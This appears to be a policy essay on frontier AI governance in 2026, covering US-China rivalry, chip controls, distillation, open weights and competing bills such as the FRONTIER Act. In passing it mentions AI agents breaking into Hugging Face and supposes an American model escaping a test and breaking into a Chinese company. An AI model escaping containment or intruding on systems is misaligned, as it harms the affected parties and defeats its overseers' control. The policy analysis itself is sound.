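According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as proof that Washington will override a company's principles once AI becomes important enough. American analysts look at China's registration rules and party channels and conclude that its AI companies are effectively nationalised. Both groups have evidence for their views, but each tends to mistake the other country's improvisation for a single plan.

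Chinese analysts could easily misread the US measures. Even Fried, a fellow at the Hudson Institute in Washington, writes that the executive order of 2 June "requires" companies to give the government early access, although the order makes it voluntary. Zhou Li (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, treats American policy as a turn towards state control and reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was encouraging leading AI companies to put about 5 per cent of their shares into a government-chosen vehicle. But Zhou also notes the contradiction in using AI against Iran while calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and concludes that the US government is divided over who should control AI.

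These readings can be self-fulfilling. Suppose Washington tightens chip controls because it believes Chinese companies serve the PLA. Beijing then has a stronger reason to allocate scarce chips itself and put national projects first, which makes the companies look more like arms of the state. American officials can use that to justify further restrictions and closer ties with their own developers. Companies in both countries lose independence, and foreign customers have more reason to distrust them. A government is also more likely to consider sabotaging a laboratory it believes is a weapons project.

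### Chips at home and abroad

In October 2022, the United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It needed help from allies. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has not let it sell those machines to China.

In November 2026 Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip Chinese companies could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few because they were building their own supply, and guessed that they were "probably many years behind". Official pressure to buy Chinese chips, or the option of using better chips abroad, may also have reduced the orders.

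Chinese developers can train models on advanced chips without importing them, by renting computers in another country, sending their data over the internet and downloading the finished weights. The US Commerce Department acted to restrict this on 16 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the new rule requires a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

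The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The effect on its distance from the frontier would be smaller than that sounds. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each new Moonshot model matches the best American model of four months earlier:

| Time between releases | Gap on release day | Gap just before the next release | Average gap |
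|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | 4 months | 16 months | 10 months |

The average gap grows by three months. It would grow more if the shortage also made each new model weaker, and less for China as a whole if other companies released models in between. Three months would help defenders, but it is much shorter than the multi-year lead that would let one country dominate another.

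Enforcement will be difficult because renters can hide behind shell companies, leaving data centres to work out who their real customers are. By 3 December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun.

### Distillation

Training a model on a rival's answers reduces the need for chips, because the rival has already done the computing needed to produce them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, so its usage could look like that of a busy programmer.

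Developers have taken much of the action themselves. They ban accounts, look for similar requests across many accounts and hide the detailed reasoning behind a model's answers. In September 2025 Anthropic also stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were based.

Fried sees US limits on access to frontier models as partly a defence against distillation. But a limit based on nationality mainly stops people who are honest about their nationality. The accounts in Anthropic's complaint were already breaking its rules, and their users would presumably have lied about their nationality too. Checks on identity and payment would make distillation campaigns more expensive, but would also somewhat reduce every customer's privacy.

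Even perfect enforcement would not stop Chinese progress, because Chinese developers also do their own research. Zhou reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding and reproducing software flaws, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5. A model built only by copying others would not normally outscore them, though one test doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is better overall.

### Nobody can take back open weights

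The estimated gap between open and closed models depends on the task. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about five months behind in AISI's cyber tests, while Epoch AI estimated a gap of about three months in general ability in late 2025. Zhou reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in an overall ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. American developers have released stronger models since then. They also use new models internally before releasing them, so comparisons of released models understate their lead.

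Open weights are free to download but can be expensive to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need about 20 of them just to load the model. GLM-5.3, with 743 billion weights, would need six. A laptop can't run either model, but a criminal group can rent the hardware. Chip controls can therefore limit how many copies of a model a country runs, but they can't withdraw weights that are already public.

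Beijing can take a chatbot off the Chinese market, but it also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, even if someone uses them against a Chinese hospital. It could tell its companies to stop publishing weights, and would be more likely to succeed than Washington. But it would lose an inexpensive way of spreading Chinese technology, and developers elsewhere would continue. According to Zhou, Meta published the weights of a version of its strongest model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026. The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers also defend publication, partly because security teams can inspect open models and adapt them for defence.

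### Europe and the "kill switch"

When the June directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the French Council for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Affairs called the withdrawal "the materialization of the kill switch". Fried reports that the episode shocked European policymakers and thinks Washington underestimated the effect. Few Europeans can have depended on Fable 5, which had been on sale for only three days. The withdrawal alarmed them because they had long assumed that paying customers would keep their access, which ended with a single letter on a Friday.

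Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, warns Europeans against the opposite mistake, "techno-politicization", by which he means choosing technology for political reasons and ending up with worse armed forces. Palantir sells software to armed forces, so Karp has an interest in their choice. His warning is still fair, because a European model that no foreigner can switch off is of little use to a hospital if it misses the security flaws that attackers find.

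Fried advises organisations to find out whether they can move their work to another model, and to treat loss of access as a risk alongside poor performance and hacking. Running an open-weight model on its own servers gives an organisation the best protection against a sudden cut-off. Zhou says Europe is already adopting open models, including Chinese ones, to reduce its dependence on a single American supplier. Users of these models then have to maintain the safeguards themselves.

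The European Union has given itself more legal authority over frontier models than the US government has. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and order a model off the market. But it can't make an American company supply a model if the US government forbids it.

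Europe is therefore trying to build its own supply. On 13 November Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told EU leaders in Dublin that Europe plans to build seven large AI computing centres, called "gigafactories", for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. She put the cost of wider technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more. The centres would protect Europe if Washington ordered an American cloud company to restrict its service, but Zhou says Europe gets 60 per cent of its AI chips from Nvidia, and Washington can restrict those as well. Chips that Europe has already installed are safer, since an exporter can't easily take them back.

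### British testers and middle powers

Britain has relied more on testing other countries' models than on building its own. As written, the June directive also applied to AISI's British staff, but by July the institute was testing Mythos 5. Unlike CAISI, AISI still publishes results, so Britons can learn more about some American models from their government than Americans can from theirs.

Testing gives Britain knowledge of AI models and some influence over their safeguards, but does not guarantee their supply. Computing power is also a problem. In April 2026 OpenAI paused a data-centre project in north-east England that could have used up to 31,000 chips. According to Zhou, industrial electricity there cost about four times as much as in the United States, and a grid connection could take three to eight years.

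Some people want the "middle powers", countries with money and talent but no leading developer, to build models together. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said Canada was working with other democracies to avoid being forced to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies. A year earlier, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think-tank, had proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. It would pool public money, researchers and chips.

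Such a project would give its members their own model weights, which neither the gigafactories nor British testing would do. But it would start late, and its governments would have to agree on who could use the model and for what. A more modest version could adapt a good open-weight model, secure it and run it on allied computers. That model would stay a few months behind the frontier, but it might be enough for many purposes.

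### Have US restrictions pushed users towards Chinese models?

The rise of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter clearly began long before the Fable 5 suspension in June 2026. A study by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz found that their share of the platform's traffic rose from about 1 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025. Lawfare's figure of 61 per cent dates from July 2026, the month after the suspension, though it doesn't measure exactly the same thing.

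The suspension is also a poor test, because Anthropic cut off Americans as well as foreigners and kept selling its older models. Price is a simpler explanation for much of the change, since Zhou says Chinese models cost much less than comparable American ones, sometimes less than a tenth as much.

The Cairo Review suggests that unpredictable US decisions give Chinese models another selling point. This is plausible, especially for governments and large firms, which plan years ahead. The OpenRouter usage data, which may not include these customers, show a strong move towards Chinese models but do not show that US restrictions caused it. Better evidence would be a larger shift among foreign customers than among American ones after a restriction that affected only foreigners.

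### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

The US and Chinese governments discussed a dialogue on frontier models around Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. By September, AI had become part of their trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). They then put two promises in writing, but made the later, more dramatic ones mostly in speeches and interviews.

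| Date in 2026 | In writing | In speech |
|---|---|---|
| 23–25 September, Xi's visit to Washington | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, to meet next in November, and a channel for AI incidents | |
| 10 November | | Bessent says the two sides will share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel |
| 19–20 November, Shenzhen and after | China's account has Xi calling for coordination on safety and for AI to remain "under human control" | Trump mentions "joint guardrails", and Bessent describes an agreement on military decisions |

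The September promises appear in both governments' records, but the two sides differ on what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it "AI" throughout. The wording itself matters little, but the difference shows that even the written record includes points only one side has confirmed.

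Bessent gave more detail about the alert channel in his November speech, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a quick call through the channel might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later, public statements still didn't make clear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

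The military agreement is less certain. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence, he said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", a much narrower promise. Voice of America did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention military decisions or joint guardrails. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

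In November 2024 the White House recorded that Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That earlier agreement was clearer than Bessent's version, which covers far more decisions but sets a low standard, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in seconds is also "involved". Bessent's standard might not have changed anything about the strike on the school in Minab.

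Trump also told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed robust regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the military agreement in writing and say which decisions it covers.

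## How could control be divided between companies and governments?

Even if Trump and Xi reached a firm agreement, each government would still have to decide how much control its own companies keep. In the United States, proposals at the end of 2026 ranged from requiring companies to publish a safety plan to outright state ownership. The table shows which of the five decision rights each proposal would move from the company to the state or, in the last row, to an international body.

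| Arrangement | Custody of weights | Release | Access | Permitted uses | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure laws | No | No | No | No | No |
| Embedded evaluators | No | No | No | No | No |
| Compulsory tests without a veto | No | No | No | No | No |
| Power to block a release | No | In an emergency | In an emergency | In an emergency | No |
| Licensing | Through security conditions | Yes | Through conditions | Through conditions | No |
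| Defence contracting | Military copies | Military versions | Military versions | Military versions | No |
| Public equity stake | No | No | No | No | A small part |
| Full nationalisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| International agency | No | If a treaty allows | If a treaty allows | If a treaty allows | No |

The first three arrangements give outsiders information about a model but no say over it. The information is still useful, because officials who know little about a model will use any power over it badly.

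### Disclosure laws

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and from 2028 will also require a yearly independent audit, a requirement that the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for a state law.

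These laws have the advantage of already being in place. They also don't require legislators to know which safeguards work, because each company writes its own plan and the state can penalise it for breaking that plan. But a company can comply by writing a lax plan and following it. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that the California and New York laws don't let any regulator halt a release or demand a particular safeguard. The fines are also small. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

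OpenAI supports all three laws, and Anthropic backed those in California and New York. The developers' support is a reason to suspect that the laws require little of them, though it also made the laws easier to pass.

### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given access similar to an employee's to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

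An evaluator working inside a company can see how it uses a model on its own research months before release, which no test of a finished product can show. But METR has less power than a bank examiner, whose agency can order the bank to stop. METR can only publish, and the company can end the arrangement, which gives evaluators who want to stay a reason to be tactful. The two companies support this system because they designed it. It would be much stronger if a law required it and an agency acted on the findings.

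### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the main frontier AI bill in Congress, would do both for the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). It came out of a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Institute for Law & AI says Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities had persuaded her to support one.

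The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and sorts their developers by size:

- Every developer of such a model must publish a report on it before or at release, and report critical safety incidents.
- Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year.
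- Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also retain a licensed "independent verification organization", which reports to the government at least every six months.

In exchange, states could no longer set their own requirements for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 among the state laws targeted.

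The verifiers would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough, which is harder to game than a check on whether the company followed its own plan. Under the bill, precautions are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass even if it were quite dangerous.

Fathom, a group that supports the bill, wants verifiers to compete and to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill provides for this only in part. Officials must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved prove inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer ignored the advice. But victims of a disaster could sue the verifier only with clear evidence of wilful misconduct. Among opponents, the Cato Institute fears that strict auditors will push developers to suppress lawful speech, though it likes the idea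 of a single light federal rule. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry also objected to the audits in the earlier draft.

The bill's strongest provision is a power to stop a model. If the Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can order its developer to suspend release, internal use or further development. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary normally has to give the company a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding. Violating an order carries penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully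 can go to prison for up to ten years.

The same section protects developers from other officials, since no part of the government, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. That would matter to Anthropic because the Commerce Department reserved "the right to reevaluate" the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it lifted them, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, a repeat of the June order would be unenforceable if officials had based it substantially on such a risk. They might avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as keeping American technology from foreigners.

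### Who has to prove the danger?

The draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October also contains a blocking power, but a much narrower one. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe the bill's main terms.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
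| Harm that justifies a block | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same figures |
| Who can stop the model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| When the company must stop | When it receives the order | When the court orders it |
| Who must prove the case | The Secretary, at a hearing after the provisional order | The Commerce Department, before any order |
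| How the court treats officials' judgement | It overturns a final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful | It decides every question "without deference" |
| Evaluators | Need a government licence | Register and certify themselves |
| Stricter standards later | Commerce can write them | Congress must pass another law |

The government has to justify blocking a model under both texts, but the FRONTIER Act keeps the model off the market while the case is argued. The company ordinarily can't go to court until the Secretary issues a final order, and then it has to show that the decision was arbitrary or unlawful, which is harder than showing that it was mistaken. Under Anthropic's draft, the model can stay on sale until Commerce persuades a judge to block it. The judge must also consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode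 objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

Hashim calls the draft "much weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. He thinks it might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, because it would also prevent state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expects self-certified auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits". But Hashim thinks the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research.

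Anthropic's caution is understandable, because in 2026 it lost a product to an export order and Pentagon business to two designations, and officials imposed all three before it could respond. In June, though, it had itself asked for governments to have the power to block dangerous releases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. It had also wanted state laws to stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposal, according to Quartz (2026).

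Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that the company had only translated its June framework into bill language for a few congressional offices, and that the text didn't include everything it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would accept. His objection is fair, since legislators rarely give a company more regulation than it asks for. Cimino has promised to revise the passage on state laws, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

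The dispute has already held up legislation. Newsquawk, a market news service, relayed a Punchbowl report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The company wanted public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department continuing power to block models.

The order of events in the FRONTIER Act suits an emergency better, because a company can resume selling a model but nobody can undo an attack. But 45 days is a long time to let an administration with a record of punishing a particular developer act without a judge. A US federal judge can grant an emergency restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. A similar limit on the Secretary's first order would answer most of Anthropic's complaint without leaving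 a dangerous model on sale.

### OpenAI's tests without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, argues that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules for frontier AI. It proposes that CAISI test the most capable models before their public release, once the centre has enough staff and equipment. The tests would be compulsory, but CAISI could only recommend precautions, not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

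This plan would be quick, and it wouldn't give officials a way to punish companies they dislike. A developer that ignored a published warning would also struggle to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the harm. But the plan relies on embarrassment, which may not be enough when a rival is close behind. It also lets a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI misses its deadline, which would probably happen sometimes on a budget of $10 million a year. OpenAI does ask Congress to give CAISI proper funding, secure computers and the power to pay competitive salaries.

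The plan would build on the state laws and then override them, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint, notes that the blueprint came out the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders and that Obernolte and Trahan published their first draft.

By September OpenAI was asking for more. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and endorsed four California bills that were awaiting the governor's decision. One would designate independent organisations to assess AI risks, and another would regulate AI auditors. He admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills and reconsidered after the recent jump in capabilities. Eighteen months earlier he had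 wanted cooperation with the federal government to be purely voluntary. He now also wants governments to agree on when development should "slow or stop", but doesn't say who could enforce a stop.

### Licences

A licence requirement keeps a model off the market until officials approve it, whereas a blocking power lets it go on sale unless they act. Just Security's essay proposes licences for the largest training runs, along with a power to pause a release when a model crosses a defined line. Officials would enforce both partly through the supply of chips, which comes from a few manufacturers and cloud companies. The pause would leave developers free to train and test their models, as the essay says, but a licence for training runs would restrict training directly.

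Requiring a licence is the surest way to prevent a bad release, and it takes the decision away from a company that profits from releasing the model. But an understaffed agency would create a backlog, and established developers could afford to wait longer than new ones. Licensing thresholds based on computing power also track a model's cost better than its danger, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computing power.

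Altman supported licences in 2023 and later changed his mind. A U.S. Senate bill in the last Congress, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead put an evaluation programme in the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

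### The state as customer, shareholder or owner

The government could also gain control by paying developers as defence contractors. The Cairo Review predicts this arrangement, and Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that developers' relationship to the government would come to resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. The Pentagon already buys fighter jets this way, so it wouldn't need a new system. Such contracts would secure the military's supply of AI but would do little to control what a developer sells to everyone else. They would also leave the limits on military use to private negotiation, which is how the quarrel over Claude began.

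A public equity stake would instead let taxpayers share the profits if AI makes a few companies enormously rich, partly by replacing workers. Trump has shown interest in the idea. At Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion, the 5 per cent stake that Bessent has reportedly encouraged would be worth $19 billion, or about $55 for each American. It would not give the government control of the board, but it would give the government a financial interest in a company it regulates. If blocking a model cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, the public would lose $1.9 billion. If the government owned shares in only some developers, officials would also be tempted to go easier on those.

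Full nationalisation would remove the shareholders who push for an early release and could end the race between American companies. Ackerman wants it because he regards AI as a weapon. A large package of draft AI legislation from the office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, mentions "potential nationalization", though most of the package concerns other matters, such as children's safety online. Mentioning nationalisation in a draft is far from authorising it, but it shows that the idea is no longer confined to the left.

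A US president probably couldn't nationalise a developer without Congress. In 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them. The Constitution would also require the government to pay the owners a fair price. Google's AI work would be very hard to separate from its search engine and cloud business. Even if a takeover succeeded, there would be no outside developer able to refuse officials' requests, and the takeover wouldn't stop open-weight models from improving abroad.

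### An agency on the nuclear model

National rules can't stop a race between countries, but an international body might help. Lehane suggested one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), possibly including China. If the United States and China could each check that the other had slowed down, both might accept limits that neither would adopt alone. Under a more modest version in OpenAI's June plan, the AI safety institutes of democratic countries would develop common tests and share information about incidents.

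The IAEA has limits as a model for controlling AI. It can report violations to the UN Security Council, but it can't force a government to stop. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, keep their weapons and decide which civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI agency with the same rules would therefore restrict almost every country except the United States and China, which lead in AI.

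Inspectors would also have a harder job than they do with enriched uranium, which has few uses, because a data centre that is training a forbidden model can look much like one that is serving customers. The most likely result in the next few years is an agency that collects reports and compares tests. That could still be useful, since the American and Chinese governments have not yet settled who would answer an emergency call about an AI incident.

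### One model under three systems

Suppose an American developer large enough to be covered by every rule in the FRONTIER Act finishes a model on 1 March. The model is far better at breaking into computers than anything on sale. Hospitals and water companies want to use it to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. A rival will have an equally good model on 1 June.

Under *disclosure laws*, the company decides when to release a model and to whom, relying on its own tests and its published safety plan. It can sell the model immediately or give it only to defenders for three months. If it releases the model, it has to publish a report, and a state can sue if the company broke its plan. Hospitals that the company leaves out can't appeal, and neither can anyone who thinks the release is reckless. This is the fastest system, but it depends entirely on the company's judgement.

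Under the FRONTIER Act, if a company's verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier must refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then serve a provisional order. The evidence at that stage would be the verifier's report and whatever the department's own experts can add. The order can apply to some users and not others, so the Secretary could forbid a public release but let hospitals use the model.

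The company has until 15 March to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must share the evidence and justify the order, but may choose the official who runs the hearing. If the company asks on the last day, the decision is due by 14 April. A final order issued that day would last until 13 July, six weeks after the rival's model is ready. The company could then go to the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within ten days, and after that to the D.C. Circuit. The hospitals have no right to a hearing of their own.

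On 1 June the company will want to argue that the order has become pointless. It can ask the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. But the bill exempts publicly available information only if it comes from a source other than an AI model, so the rival's model wouldn't count. This rule would have weakened Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5, that other models could do the same things. The Secretary would have to make a separate finding to stop the rival, and if the rival were a Chinese company publishing its weights, an American order would achieve little. From then on, keeping the first model from defenders could do more harm than good.

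Under a *licence* system, the company submits its test results on 1 March and can't release the model until an agency approves it. If the law gives the agency 60 days, the decision would come by 30 April, leaving the company about a month of its lead. The company could appeal a refusal in court, and a well-written law would let the agency approve early access for defenders. But if the agency were short of staff, the hospitals might still be waiting for access when the rival's model appeared.

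Under Anthropic's draft, the first steps would resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, with an evaluator reporting to Commerce within 72 hours. The department would then have to prepare a full case for a judge. If the company was already selling the model, attackers could use it in the meantime unless the judge granted a temporary order.

A three-month lead leaves little time for any of these procedures. The defenders do best when they get the model in March and the public doesn't get it until the most urgent repairs are done. A company can arrange this under a disclosure law, and officials can under the other two laws. The law mainly determines what happens when the company or the officials choose badly.

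### What changes in January 2027?

The present Congress ends on 3 January, and every bill it hasn't passed will lapse. The FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, which puts Trahan in the majority and Obernolte in the minority.

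That doesn't guarantee the bill will pass more easily. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the earlier draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Josh Gottheimer, a commission leader, said in the spring that the group was preparing an agenda in case Democrats won the House, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. A Democratic version could well require more of developers and leave more power to the states.

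The state laws also strengthen the Democrats' position. RAISE and SB 315 take effect two days before the new Congress begins, so California, New York and Illinois will still have their rules if negotiations fail. Republicans who want to override those rules will have to offer a serious federal law in return. Democrats still need some Republican support, because most bills require 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto whatever passes. He would be more likely to sign a bill that overrides state AI laws, as his White House wants, but many Democrats would find such a bill harder to support.

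Money and legal status for CAISI look like the easiest part to agree on. In June, the House Science Committee advanced an Obernolte bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI also wants the centre put into law. Both parties and the two leading developers support independent audits, so these have a fair chance. A blocking power is less certain because the parties, the White House and Anthropic would all have to agree on who can use it. Licences and nationalisation have very little chance while Trump is president.

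Congressional committees can investigate without the president's signature. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. A committee could demand the unpublished testing framework, CAISI's unreleased results and the reasoning behind the June export order. Those documents would show how officials have used their existing powers, which Congress ought to know before it gives them more.
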